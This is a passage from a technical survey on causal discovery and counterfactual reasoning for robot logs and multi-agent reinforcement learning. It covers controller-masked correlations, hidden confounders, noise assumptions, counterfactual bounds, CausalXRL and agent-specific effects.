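Kennaway names cruise control as one everyday case of a general problem and demonstrates it with a simple simulated controller. In a car, O would be the throttle, P the speed, R the set speed and D the combined push of slopes and wind:

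dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D.

Kennaway held R at zero, set k to 100 and let D vary slowly and randomly for 1,000 simulated seconds. The correlation with speed was 0.002 for throttle and 0.043 for disturbance. He counted anything below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero, yet both variables directly drive the speed. Throttle and disturbance had a correlation of −0.999, although the disturbance affects the throttle only through the speed.

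We can see why from the equations. With R at zero, the speed is proportional to the throttle's rate of change, and the average of O × dO/dt over a run of length T is

[O(T)² − O(0)²] / 2T.

The throttle stays within limits, so this average shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Collecting more data therefore makes the correlation smaller. Changing k doesn't restore the correlation, as long as the controller still works. Kennaway also added a delay between throttle and speed and compared values at different times, which made little difference.

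Control systems are designed to cancel disturbances. This weakens the usual defence of faithfulness, which is that separate causal effects would cancel exactly only by a rare coincidence.

If the analyst measures the disturbance D (the slope and the wind) exactly, the link reappears, because O + D equals P. But when Kennaway left out a part of the disturbance whose correlation with the whole was only 0.31, the correlation between speed and the sum of throttle and measured disturbance fell from 1 to 0.13. Kennaway's system is far simpler than a robot, but robots contain many controllers of this kind, for example in their joints. A missing arrow in a graph learned from a robot's log could therefore mean that the controller works very well.

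Random shifts can reveal the link here too, but they have to be fast. The controller cancels a slow push on the throttle, as it would any other disturbance. Kennaway's simulated controller settles in about a hundredth of a second, so the shifts would have to change faster than that. If that isn't possible, an engineer would have to disconnect the controller and set the throttle by hand.

### Causes missing from the log

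Hidden variables break the Markov condition. Lee and colleagues imagine a company that lets owners of household robots choose whether the robot follows them from room to room. People who trust robots are more likely to switch the feature on, and they probably also use the robot more, so trust confounds the feature's effect on use. A survey measures trust imperfectly, so adjusting for the answers leaves some of the bias. Sensor readings pose a similar problem.

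Robots have an advantage over doctors and customers here because a policy can respond only to its inputs. If the log contains all of them, including anything the policy remembers, adjusting for them removes the confounding between the action and its result. Confounding can remain if the log omits an input.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, built such a case with simulated patients who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They treated 1,000 of these patients using a good policy designed with full knowledge of the simulator. They then deleted blood glucose and diabetes from the records, learned the transition probabilities from the remaining data, and trained a new policy on the learned model. By two standard estimates, the new policy was better than the old one, but it did worse when they ran it in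 the simulator.

They found the fault by looking at individual counterfactuals. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge. Dangerous glucose levels were rare and hidden from the model, so it had learned to predict discharge when a patient's other signs were normal and treatment stopped. The old policy probably made this worse, because it could take glucose into account before stopping treatment.

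Randomly shifting the actions also helps when there are hidden causes. The shift is an instrumental variable, or instrument, because it is independent of the hidden causes and affects the outcome only through the action. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that an instrument can identify even counterfactuals if the outcome always rises, or always falls, as the noise increases. The instrument must also have at least as many values as the action and influence the action strongly, and some technical conditions must hold.

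### What are the variables?

All of this assumes that the variables are well chosen. Suppose a log contains a "clutter" score that counts boxes and people together. A score of five could then mean five boxes or five people. If the robot reacts differently to boxes and people, do(clutter = 5) has no single effect, and an arrow from clutter to speed has no definite meaning, however much data supports it.

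With camera images, nobody can write down the variables in advance. Causal representation learning tries to recover the underlying variables and the arrows between them from raw data. The simplest version is independent component analysis, where the underlying variables S do not influence one another and the data are X = f(S) for an unknown, invertible mixing function f.

As Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues explain, the factors can be recovered under certain conditions when f is linear. One condition is that at most one factor is normally distributed. If two independent normal factors have the same variance, we can rotate them by any angle and get two new independent normal factors that fit the data equally well. When f is nonlinear, independence alone does not determine the factors. Cameras fall under the nonlinear case, because the positions of a robot and a box affect the pixels in a highly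 nonlinear way. The negative result also applies to causal representation learning, because a method for arbitrary graphs must handle the graph with no arrows.

Observing an auxiliary variable can make the factors identifiable. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues cite a proof by Hyvärinen and colleagues that this works if the factors are independent of one another given that variable and their distributions change enough with it. On a robot, the auxiliary variable might be the command just sent to the arm.

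Even then, the factors have no names or units, since reordering or rescaling them changes nothing in the data. A person still has to decide, for example, that factor 7 is the distance to the nearest pedestrian. If a network splits an image into neat factors without any auxiliary information, their neatness is not evidence that they are the real causes.

### Would it have crashed anyway?

Suppose the variables are right and every arrow is known. Engineers randomly set a robot's speed to fast or slow on each of a huge number of runs, and it collides on 40% of the fast runs and 10% of the slow ones. The robot has just collided on a fast run. What is the chance that it would have collided even if it had gone slowly?

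Noise specific to each run, such as where people were standing, determines what would have happened at either speed. The following table shows two ways of dividing 100 runs, both of which fit the experiment perfectly.

| What would have happened | Slowing never causes a collision | Slowing sometimes causes one |
|---|---|---|
| Collision at either speed | 10 runs | 0 runs |
| Collision only when fast | 30 runs | 40 runs |
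| Collision only when slow | 0 runs | 10 runs |
| No collision at either speed | 60 runs | 50 runs |

Both columns give 40 collisions at fast speed and 10 at slow speed. In the left column, 10 of the 40 fast collisions (25%) would have happened at slow speed too, while in the right column none would have. The right column could be correct if, for example, a slow robot never hits a pedestrian but sometimes gets hit from behind by a forklift.

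No other division can go outside this range. The runs that collide at either speed can't exceed the 10 that collide when slow, and they can't be fewer than zero. In general, if the observed outcome had probability p and the outcome of interest has probability q under the other action, the counterfactual probability lies between

max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p).

With p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the limits are 0 and 25%.

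The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause. Here it is between 75% and 100%, and more experiments can't narrow this range because no run can be both fast and slow. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) states that frequency data alone cannot identify this probability, even without confounding. Oberst and Sontag show that the same problem affects Markov decision processes with more than two outcomes, even if we know every transition probability.

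Rerunning a simulated episode at a slower speed with the same random seed gives a single answer, but that answer depends on how the programmer turned random numbers into events. Two simulators with identical probabilities can therefore give different answers for the same run.

Measuring more about each run helps. *Causes of Effects* (2021) narrows the bounds by combining a known causal diagram with measured covariates. Suppose the floor is wet on 20 of every 100 runs. On those 20, the robot would collide 18 times if it went fast and 8 times if it went slowly. On the 80 dry runs, it would collide 22 times if it went fast and 2 times if it went slowly. The totals are still 40 and 10. But at least 6 and at most 8 of the wet runs must collide at both speeds, as do at most 2 of the dry runs. So between 6 and 10 of the 40 fast collisions would also have happened at the slow speed, and the range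 narrows to 15–25%. If we also know that the floor was wet on the run in question, the range is 6/18 to 8/18, or 33–44%.

### Assumptions that give a single number

Many published methods give one number instead of a range, and they get it by assuming something about the noise. *Noise monotonicity* is the simplest such assumption. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, use it to identify effects that pass through other agents, but it applies equally to one. It says that the values of a variable have a fixed order, and that a higher noise value never lowers the variable in that order, whatever the values of its parents. The joint probability that X would take the value x₁ under parents p₁, x₂ under parents p₂, and so on is then

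max(0, minᵢ P(X ≤ xᵢ | pᵢ) − maxᵢ P(X < xᵢ | pᵢ)).

In the collision example, "safe" ranks below "collision". The probability of an outcome at or below "collision" is 1 at both speeds, and the probability of an outcome below "collision" is 0.6 when fast and 0.9 when slow. The formula gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and dividing this by 0.4, the probability of a collision when fast, gives 25%.

Under this assumption, every run has a single level of bad luck between 0 and 1. Fast runs collide above 0.6 and slow runs above 0.9, so a quarter of the fast runs that collided would also have collided at low speed. The assumption is reasonable if bad luck means only how close a person stepped in front of the robot. It fails if forklifts sometimes hit slow robots from behind.

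With more than two outcomes, the answer also depends on the order in which the outcomes are assigned to ranges of the noise. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes. Under the action taken, their probabilities are 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%. Under the alternative, they are 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Outcome 2 occurred, so if the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the noise was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, noise in that range produces outcome 3. If the order is instead 1, 2, 4, 3, it produces outcome 4. Both orders predict the same results for every possible experiment.

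Triantafyllou and colleagues measured how much error a wrong order causes in the estimated effects, using a simulation where six agents choose to go up, down or straight through a network. Some wrong orders caused large errors. The exact reverse of the right order caused little error, which makes sense because reversing both the order and the noise gives back the same model.

Outcomes such as "delivered", "stuck" and "turned back" have no natural order, and Oberst and Sontag wanted a model that doesn't need one. Their *Gumbel-max* model draws a separate noise value gⱼ for each possible outcome, from a skewed distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and selects the outcome with the highest value of

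log pⱼ + gⱼ.

This selects each outcome with probability pⱼ. For a counterfactual, the program samples noise values that fit what happened, then uses them to select again with the probabilities for the other action.

Oberst and Sontag prove that the Gumbel-max model satisfies *counterfactual stability*, which means that the outcome can switch from i to j only if the change of action multiplies j's probability by more than it multiplies i's. In the example with four outcomes, the change of action leaves the probability of outcome 2 the same, lowers that of outcome 3, and multiplies that of outcome 4 by 2.5. The outcome therefore cannot switch from 2 to 3. The model gives a 77% chance of staying at outcome 2 and a 23% chance of switching to outcome 4. For the collision, it gives 25%, the same as noise monotonicity.

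Counterfactual stability is attractive, but it doesn't determine the 77%, which comes from the Gumbel noise. Oberst and Sontag say that data cannot distinguish their mechanism from any other with the same probabilities. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, found a case where the Gumbel-max result looks wrong. An agent could have moved to any of three states and moved to state 1. From a different starting state, it would move to state 0 with probability 0.4 or state 2 with probability 0.6. After the observed move to state 1, the Gumbel-max model raises the 0.6 to 0.65, even though state 2 was possible the first time and didn't occur.

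Lally and colleagues propose *counterfactual monotonicity* to exclude such cases. Seeing an outcome must not make it less likely in the counterfactual, and failing to see a possible outcome must not make it more likely. In their example, this forces the probabilities back to exactly 0.4 and 0.6. In the collision example, it raises the lower limit from 0 to 10%, because slow runs collide 10% of the time. This seems milder than assuming Gumbel noise, but the forklift example violates it too.

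### Bijective models

For continuous quantities such as energy use, researchers often assume a *bijective* model. In such a model, for each setting of the parents, every noise value produces a different outcome, so we can recover the noise exactly from the observed values. Special cases include models with additive noise and models in which the parents also scale the noise.

A yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the robot collides, rarely fits this assumption. The noise would need exactly two values. If it is also independent of the robot's speed, the collision rates at the two speeds would have to be equal or add up to 100%, which rules out rates such as 40% and 10%.

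Bijectivity doesn't guarantee identifiability either. In the delivery robot's run on Tuesday, noise of 7 watt-hours led to an estimate of 35 + 7 = 42 at normal speed. If the noise is symmetric around zero and its sign flips at normal speed, the answer becomes 35 − 7 = 28, but every experiment on the fleet would still come out the same.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues rule this out for a single continuous outcome under two conditions. The noise must be independent of the parents, and the outcome must either always rise with the noise or always fall with it. The counterfactual outcome then has the same rank as the observed one. If Tuesday's run used more energy than 90% of slow runs with an obstacle, then at normal speed it would have used more than 90% of normal-speed runs with an obstacle. This is plausible if a soft tyre caused Tuesday's 7 extra watt-hours, because a soft tyre increases energy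 use at any speed.

Such conditions are still needed when a neural network is fitted to the data. According to *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023), a bijective learned model gives identifiable counterfactuals if all models that fit the data recover the same noise, up to a relabelling that does not depend on the parents. The sign flip changes the answer because it relabels the noise in a way that depends on speed.

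"Rising with the noise" also has no obvious meaning for an outcome with several dimensions, such as a position on the floor. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the idea using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Its result assumes no hidden confounding.

### When to report a range

Checking a noise model against average results can't show that it is right. In the left column of the collision table, 10 of the 40 fast collisions would also have been collisions at slow speed, and none of the 60 safe runs would have been. In the right column, none of the 40 fast collisions would have been collisions at slow speed, but 10 of the 60 safe runs would have been. Both columns give the correct total of 10 slow collisions. Lally and colleagues found that the Gumbel-max model closely matched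 the true average return of a new policy in a simulated grid world, but we should expect this from any noise model with the right transition probabilities.

It is better to report a range when the conclusion depends on the noise assumption and nobody can give a physical reason for that assumption. After the fast collision, the probability that the robot would still have collided at the slow speed is between 0 and 25%. Any value in that range means that slowing down would probably have prevented the collision, so the noise assumption isn't needed. But if slow runs collided 30% of the time, the range would be 0–75%. Reporting only the upper figure would suggest that the collision was bad luck, a conclusion that would rest entirely on noise monotonicity.

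Computing ranges used to be impractical for long episodes because a fully general model needs one noise value for every possible assignment of next states to state–action pairs. A task with 10 states and 4 actions needs 10⁴⁰ values. Lally and colleagues proved that the exact bounds on these ranges reduce to short formulas when there are no hidden confounders. Computing the bounds was 4 to 251 times as fast as using the Gumbel-max model on the same five simulated tasks.

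The bounds are wider, and so less informative, in more random environments. Without extra assumptions, their average width was 0.10 in a fairly predictable grid world and 0.65 in a much less predictable version. Assuming both counterfactual stability and monotonicity reduced these widths only to 0.08 and 0.55.

These bounds require exact transition probabilities, which a robot's engineers will not have. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) therefore starts from a confidence interval for each probability. In the predictable grid world, it bounds the return that a better policy would have earned on 100 recorded paths. The true average return was 333, and the following table gives the average bounds.

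| Simulated paths used to learn the model | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities known | 249 | 387 |

More data brings the bounds closer to 249 and 387 but no further. The remaining gap comes from not knowing the causal model.

They also used the bounds to find the smallest number of changed actions that would guarantee a better expected result under every model in the range. In one grid-world episode, the agent had walked into a fire. Changing one action avoided the fire in most of the counterfactual paths, but none of these paths reached the goal. With two changes, over 60% did. The number computed from the Gumbel-max model was often smaller than the number needed for the guarantee. The smaller number might be right for the true system, but relying on it means trusting an assumption about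 the noise that no experiment can check.

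## What changes in the graph when several agents act?

The examples of the grid-world fire and the delivery robot's soft tyre each involved one agent. When several agents act, the causal graph gets larger, and some causes of what happens to one robot are inside another robot. Both happen even if every policy stays fixed.

Suppose eight robots share a warehouse, and each can stop or move in one of four directions. A joint action is a choice of one action for each robot, so the team has 5⁸ = 390,625 possible joint actions at every step. If ten features describe each robot, the graph has 80 features, and each might affect any of the 80 at the next step. That makes 6,400 possible arrows, compared with 100 for a single robot. A ninth robot would add 1,700 possible arrows and multiply the number of joint actions by five.

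Most of the possible arrows will be absent, because robots at opposite ends of a building can't affect each other within one step. *Causal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Grimbly, Shock and Pretorius, 2021), a review of the field, gives the example of four road junctions whose traffic lights act as separate agents. Each junction observes only the roads next to it. The first junction shares observations with the second and third, which share none with each other. If each warehouse robot could directly affect only itself and two neighbours, 2,400 possible arrows would remain, though a robot's neighbours change as robots move.

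### Two robots at a doorway

In the model that Grimbly and colleagues describe, agents move simultaneously, and the next state depends on both actions:

S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A¹_t, A²_t, U_t),

where U_t is noise. There is no arrow between the two actions, because neither robot knows the other's choice when it makes its own.

Suppose robots A and B reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. They jam if both advance, but if only one does, it gets through. The effect of A's advance depends on what B does at the same moment. If B's policy is to wait 90% of the time, making A advance causes a jam 10% of the time. "A jammed because it advanced" is therefore an incomplete explanation, because the jam also depends on B's policy.

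Whether anyone gets through the doorway is also a collider, since both robots' actions affect it. Even if the robots choose at random, exactly one of them advances in every successful passage. An engineer who studies only successes might conclude that the robots have learned to take turns.

### One graph per robot

One way to keep the graph small is to learn a separate one for each agent and treat the other agents as part of the environment. *A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Causal Discovery and Inference* (Briglia, Mariani and Zambonelli, 2025) tested this approach. Each agent first acts at random. The PC algorithm, a standard causal discovery method based on conditional independence tests, then builds a graph from that agent's own observations, actions and rewards. While the agent learns its task, the program uses the graph to predict the reward under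 do(*a*) for every available action *a* and blocks the actions with the lowest predicted rewards. The aim was to improve learning, but the results also show how useful a graph is when it leaves out the other agents.

The method was tested in three simulated tasks. In navigation, each agent goes to its own target without hitting the others. In flocking, the agents circle a target as a group. In give-way, which takes the most cooperation, they have to let each other through a narrow hallway. Agents that learned independently did better with the graphs than with the same algorithm without them in navigation, but no better in flocking and worse in give-way.

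*Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Briglia, 2026) attributes the smaller gains in strongly cooperative tasks to influences between agents, which separate graphs ignore. This is plausible for the hallway, where going forward helps only if the other robot has backed out. But the experiments didn't isolate this cause. Two algorithms that train the agents on a shared reward improved in both flocking and give-way, even though they used the same kind of separate graphs. Briglia and colleagues also had no true graph to compare with, and they acknowledge that an incorrect graph may explain the bad results. A direct test would add the other robot's action to each graph and repeat the give-way runs.

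### What one robot sees and another doesn't

Adding the other robot's action to the graph may not be enough, because that robot chose its action in response to something it observed. If that observation isn't in the log, it is a hidden confounder.

Suppose robots A and B meet at a junction, and only B can see into a side aisle. The aisle is busy on 20% of runs. B waits on 90% of the busy runs and 10% of the quiet ones. The following table gives the probability that A has to brake hard.

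| Side aisle | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | 30% | 50% |
| Quiet | 5% | 10% |

B's waiting helps A in both cases. If someone made B wait on every run, A would brake hard on 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10% of them, compared with 18% if someone made B go on every run. But to an engineer who has only A's log, which records B's movements but not B's camera data, B's caution would seem to endanger A, because A braked hard on 22% of the runs where B waited and 11% of the runs where B went.

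A's log is still a good source on A's own actions. Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that when an agent learns from its own experience, no unobserved variable influences both its exploratory actions and its rewards. They contrast this with learning from the experience of others, which is the only way A can learn about B's actions from its log.

The obvious remedy is to log every robot's inputs centrally, including anything its policy remembers. This is easy in a simulator but harder if the robots belong to different companies or if one of the "agents" is a person. Randomly changing B's actions would also work, for the same reason that it works with one agent.

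### Messages

Robots can share their private observations by sending messages. The graph then needs an arrow from each message to the policy that receives it. In *What are you saying?*, Meli, Morasso and colleagues looked for such arrows in a simulation where three agents spread out to three targets without colliding. The agents learned what to send, and each message was a pair of numbers with no agreed meaning.

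The researchers first applied integrated gradients, a feature attribution method that adds up how sensitive a network's output is to each input as that input moves from a neutral value to its actual one. The messages contributed almost nothing to the receiving agent's actions, which depended mostly on that agent's own velocity and the position of one target. The researchers then ran PCMCI+, a causal discovery algorithm for time series, on the recorded states and messages. It found links between the agents' messages and, for two agents, between each one's messages and the other's position and velocity. Meli and colleagues conclude that these two agents, whose targets were close together, used messages to avoid colliding.

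This is hard to reconcile with the first result, because a message here reaches another agent only as an input to its policy, so it can change that agent's position only by changing its actions. The paper shows attribution scores for only one of the three agents, and that agent may not have relied on messages. Or many small effects on actions may have added up over time. The links could also be false, because PCMCI+ assumes that no common cause is missing from the data. Replacing one agent's messages with random numbers and recording what the other agents do would help to settle the question.

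### Actions that a good team never tries

Even a complete log may not separate the effects of team members who always act together. Suppose two robots carry a long panel and always push with the same force *a*. The panel's acceleration is

b₁a + b₂a = (b₁ + b₂)a.

The log determines only the sum b₁ + b₂, so it fits equally well whether both robots contribute or one has a broken wheel motor and the other does all the work. The line-following robot had the same problem, but with the state in place of the second robot's action.

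Small lapses in coordination help show what each robot contributes, but only to a limited extent. Suppose each of the eight warehouse robots takes its planned action 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of its other four actions at random. In a given situation, a particular deviation by one robot alone then occurs about once in 115 visits, and a particular pair of deviations by two robots occurs about once in 8,700. Most of the 390,625 possible joint actions will never occur. A better-coordinated team deviates less often, so its log contains less evidence about each robot's contribution.

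There is a related theoretical result for learning from recorded games. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022) examines what a log must contain for a program to compute the equilibrium between two players with opposite interests, which is the pair of strategies from which neither gains by deviating alone. With one agent, the log only needs to cover the best strategy, but with two players it must generally cover the equilibrium and every case where one player deviates while the other sticks to it. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) describes these cases as a cross in the table of joint actions, and shows that for some games the log doesn't need to cover the whole cross.

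If each player has five actions, the cross covers 9 of the 25 joint actions of two players. For eight robots in one state, the equivalent would cover 33 of 390,625. The theorem is about equilibria, not explanations, but an engineer would need the same data to explain what would have happened if one robot had acted differently. Explaining what would have happened if two robots had acted differently would require data from outside the cross.

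In a simulator, an engineer can fill these gaps by shifting the robots' actions at random, as Kekić and colleagues did with one agent. Each robot needs its own random shifts, because if both panel carriers receive the same shift, their forces stay equal and the log is no more informative than before. The engineer must also decide which combinations of actions matter. If robots interact only in pairs, there are 28 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 700 to cover in each situation.

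### CausalXRL: counting units

Leaving out individual actions also shrinks the graph. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) does this for MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game in which two players gather resources, produce units and try to destroy each other. The map has 16 × 16 cells with 27 features each, or 6,912 numbers in all.

Zhang and colleagues argue that action influence models, whose arrows each belong to one action, don't work well when several agents act. In one step, a player may order one worker to harvest, another to build and three soldiers to attack, while the opponent does something similar, so no single action accounts for the resulting change. Units also have fixed abilities. Soldiers can only move and attack, so an arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base" appears whenever they attack the base, which anyone watching the game could already see.

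The method instead searches for arrows between strategic features, such as the number of Barracks (buildings that produce soldiers) each side has.

1. Experts choose the features. In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues recommend, several experts watch replays and propose features independently, argue about the disputed ones with the replay in front of them, and then vote.
2. The program replays the trained agent's games and saves the features each time one of them changes. It rescales the numerical ones so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
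3. For every ordered pair of features, *j* and *i*, the program fits a model *f* that predicts the next change in *i* from *j* and all the remaining features. The model is a sum of many small regression trees, fitted with a Bayesian method that indicates how uncertain each prediction is.
4. The program estimates the effect of *j* on *i* as

   f(j = 1, other features) − f(j = 0, other features).

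It computes many samples of this effect.
5. It keeps the arrow from *j* to *i* if the middle 95% of the samples are all positive or all negative.

The *global graph* uses samples from all the recorded games to summarise the overall strategy. A *local* model applies the same fitted trees to one moment of one game and gives each arrow a weight. In one example, blue was building a Barracks while red was producing a Heavy, a strong soldier that fights at close range. The local model had a chain from blue Barracks to blue Ranged units, which shoot from a distance, and a negative arrow from blue Ranged units to red Heavies. A few steps later, a Ranged unit from the new Barracks destroyed a red Heavy.

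The rule for the global graph can miss effects that help in some situations and hurt in others. If extra Barracks help in half of all situations and hurt in the other half, the samples fall on both sides of zero and the rule removes the arrow. Zhang and colleagues suggest sorting the samples into clusters and keeping the arrow if any cluster has a consistent effect.

### Accuracy, speed and what they measure

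To test how well the local models match the trained agents, Zhang and colleagues added actions to the features and used the models to predict the agent's next action. They left out the cases where the model had no arrow into the action. They also compared the time needed to construct the global graph with the running times of PC and FCI, a related algorithm that allows for hidden common causes.

| Task | Features | Accuracy: linear model | Accuracy: decision tree | Accuracy: CausalXRL | Time: PC | Time: FCI | Time: CausalXRL |
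|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 s | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel (two players) | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 s | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 s | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

CausalXRL was the most accurate in every task except CartPole, where the decision tree did better. Its lead over the tree was largest in MicroRTS-Lite. However, CausalXRL combines several models, each made of many trees, and such models often beat a single tree even without a causal graph. It would be fairer to compare CausalXRL with one such model given all the features. The accuracy figures also concern arrows into actions, while Zhang and colleagues' strategic graphs for MicroRTS have arrows between unit counts.

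CausalXRL's speed advantage over PC is clearer. PC may test a pair of variables many times, each time holding a different set of other variables fixed. CausalXRL fits one model per ordered pair, so 14 features need 182 models. But Yu and colleagues' rule also needs only one test per pair, and Zhang and colleagues didn't time it.

### Are the arrows right?

No true graph of MicroRTS is available for comparison, but the rules of the game imply that a few arrows must exist, because only Bases produce Workers and only Barracks produce Heavies. In an example where Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold, the arrows from blue Bases to blue Workers and from red Barracks to red Heavies appeared with a 90% interval but not with the standard 95%, so the standard threshold missed two real influences. The number of Bases may have varied too little in the recorded games for the effect to show. Raising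 the threshold to 99% removed three more arrows, including both arrows of a loop between blue Heavies and blue Ranged units that Zhang and colleagues interpret as a trade-off in the agent's production.

The graph can also contain false arrows. The method assumes that the features include every confounder, which Zhang and colleagues justify by saying that all relevant state variables are among them. Both players see the whole map, but unit counts leave out where the units are. If red soldiers are close to the blue base, the blue side may build more defenders and also lose more workers, and the graph could then contain a false arrow from defenders to lost workers.

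The published algorithm also omits the current value of *i* from the model for the change in *i*. Suppose the blue side builds Ranged units because there are many red Heavies. More Heavies can die when there are more of them, so their number would tend to fall after Ranged units appear even if the Ranged units never hit anything. Adding the current number of Heavies to the model would remove this bias.

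Even a correct arrow is difficult to interpret. The negative arrow from blue Ranged units to red Heavies depends on the rules and on both sides' policies. The rules let Ranged units damage Heavies, the blue policy sends Ranged units to attack, and the red policy may or may not keep Heavies out of range. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as surrogates for the trained policy's behaviour over the recorded games. But an arrow from red Barracks to red Heavies mostly describes the opponent's behaviour, and it may disappear against an opponent that builds mainly other soldiers.

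The MicroRTS results also provide little evidence about teams of robots that decide separately. One controller commands all the blue units and another commands all the red ones, so there are only two decision-makers, and neither has private observations. Zhang and colleagues list the reliance on experts' features and the difficulty of scaling to hundreds of variables as limitations. Eight robots with ten features each would need 80 × 79 = 6,320 models.

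### Policy graphs for cooperating agents

When each agent has its own policy and its own view, researchers have mostly used graphs that record behaviour and are not presented as causal. In a *policy graph*, each node is a simplified state, and each arrow is a transition labelled with the action taken and how often it occurred. To answer "When do you pick up a plate?", a program lists the states in which picking up a plate was the most common action.

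The simplified state can include an agent's partner. In Overcooked, a game where two cooks prepare soup together, a node might record what each cook is holding, the state of the pot, the direction of six kinds of object and where the partner is standing. Even this short description allows over 37 million states, so a policy graph built from recorded games covers only a small fraction of them. In most kitchens, a program that chose its actions from such a graph could play well without information about the partner. In a divided kitchen where neither cook could make soup alone, it needed the partner's position. Whether an explanation can leave out the other agent can therefore depend on the layout of the environment, even with the same kind of agent.

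### Which task came first?

A separate policy graph for each agent doesn't show how the agents' work fits together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) addresses this problem for cooperating agents that see only their surroundings. These agents share no clock, so nobody can tell from their separate logs, for example, whether robot 1 cleared the debris before robot 3 delivered water.

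Boggess and colleagues merge the agents' lists of completed tasks from one episode into a Hasse diagram, which shows only the orderings that are known. Suppose robot 1 clears debris and then helps to lift a beam, robot 2 puts out a fire and then helps with the same beam, and robot 3 only delivers water. In the diagram, arrows lead from "debris" and "fire" to "beam", which is labeled with robots 1 and 2. No path connects "water" to the other tasks, because its place in the order is unknown. They prove that the diagram never contradicts an agent's own order of tasks and that every agent's full list appears along some path.

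To answer "When do robots 1 and 2 lift the beam?", the program takes the diagrams of many episodes and finds the shortest logical formula that separates the points where the two robots lift the beam from the other points. Tasks whose place in the order is known can become "must" conditions, while the rest become "may" conditions. The explanation might be that the debris must be cleared and the fire put out, and that the water may need to be delivered.

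Boggess and colleagues tested this in four simulated grid worlds, using a set of separate policy graphs as the baseline. The table shows the largest version of each task, and its last two columns give the number of conditions in the answers to "when" questions.

| Simulated task | Agents | Tasks | Nodes: one Hasse diagram | Nodes: policy graphs | Conditions: Hasse method | Conditions: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
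| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 | 9 must, 2 may | 54 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 must, 11 may | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 must, 153 may | 267 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 | 8 must, 3 may | 20 |

The diagrams are much smaller than the policy graphs, but comparing node counts overstates their advantage because each diagram covers one episode, while the policy graphs cover 100. In search and rescue, the 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so each diagram only summarizes what the team did in one episode. The warehouse result is also discouraging for robotics. The robots worked so independently that the method couldn't establish any "must" conditions, and a list of 153 conditions that may matter is unusable. The list does at least show the uncertainty, whereas the baseline presented all of its 267 conditions as certain.

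The word "must" is also stronger than the evidence, which is only that one task came before another in the recorded episodes. If robot 1 always passes the debris on its way to the beam, it will always clear the debris first. The method may then report that the robots must clear the debris before they can lift the beam, even though they might be able to lift it with the debris still there. To test this, someone would have to stop robot 1 from clearing the debris and see whether the team still lifts the beam.

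## How much of a joint outcome is due to each agent?

Stopping robot 1 from clearing the debris would show whether its work mattered to the team. It wouldn't show how, because the other robots might have behaved differently in response. Suppose robots 1 and 2 enter a narrow corridor from opposite ends and jam. Here are two hypothetical versions of the incident:

- If robot 1 had sent a signal before entering, robot 2 would have taken a detour, and both would have got through.
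- If robot 1 had waited outside, robot 2 would have driven through exactly as it did, and both would have got through.

If a jam counts as 0 and a free passage as 1, changing robot 1's action raises the outcome by 1 in both the signal and wait versions. But the effect through robot 2 is 1 for the signal and 0 for the wait. This difference matters to an engineer because the signal helps only if robot 2's policy responds to it.

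### Three versions of one run

The *total counterfactual effect* is the difference that another action would have made to a recorded run. For a recorded run τ, an alternative action *a* and an outcome *y*, it is

P(Y_a = y | τ) − P(Y = y | τ),

where Y_a is the outcome if the agent had taken *a* and everyone had then responded as usual. The second term is either 1 or 0, because the run has already happened.

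An *agent-specific effect* is the part of this effect that passes through the responses of chosen agents. Triantafyllou and colleagues define it by comparing three versions of the run, all with the same noise:

1. The agent takes the alternative action, and all agents respond according to their policies.
2. The run happens as recorded.
3. The agent takes its recorded action. Afterwards, the chosen agents copy their actions from version 1, all other agents copy theirs from version 2, and the environment responds to the result.

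The agent-specific effect is the probability of *y* in version 3 minus its probability in version 2. In version 3 of the signal case, robot 1 stays silent but robot 2 takes the detour anyway, so they don't jam and the effect is 1. In version 3 of the waiting case, both robots drive in and jam, so the effect is 0.

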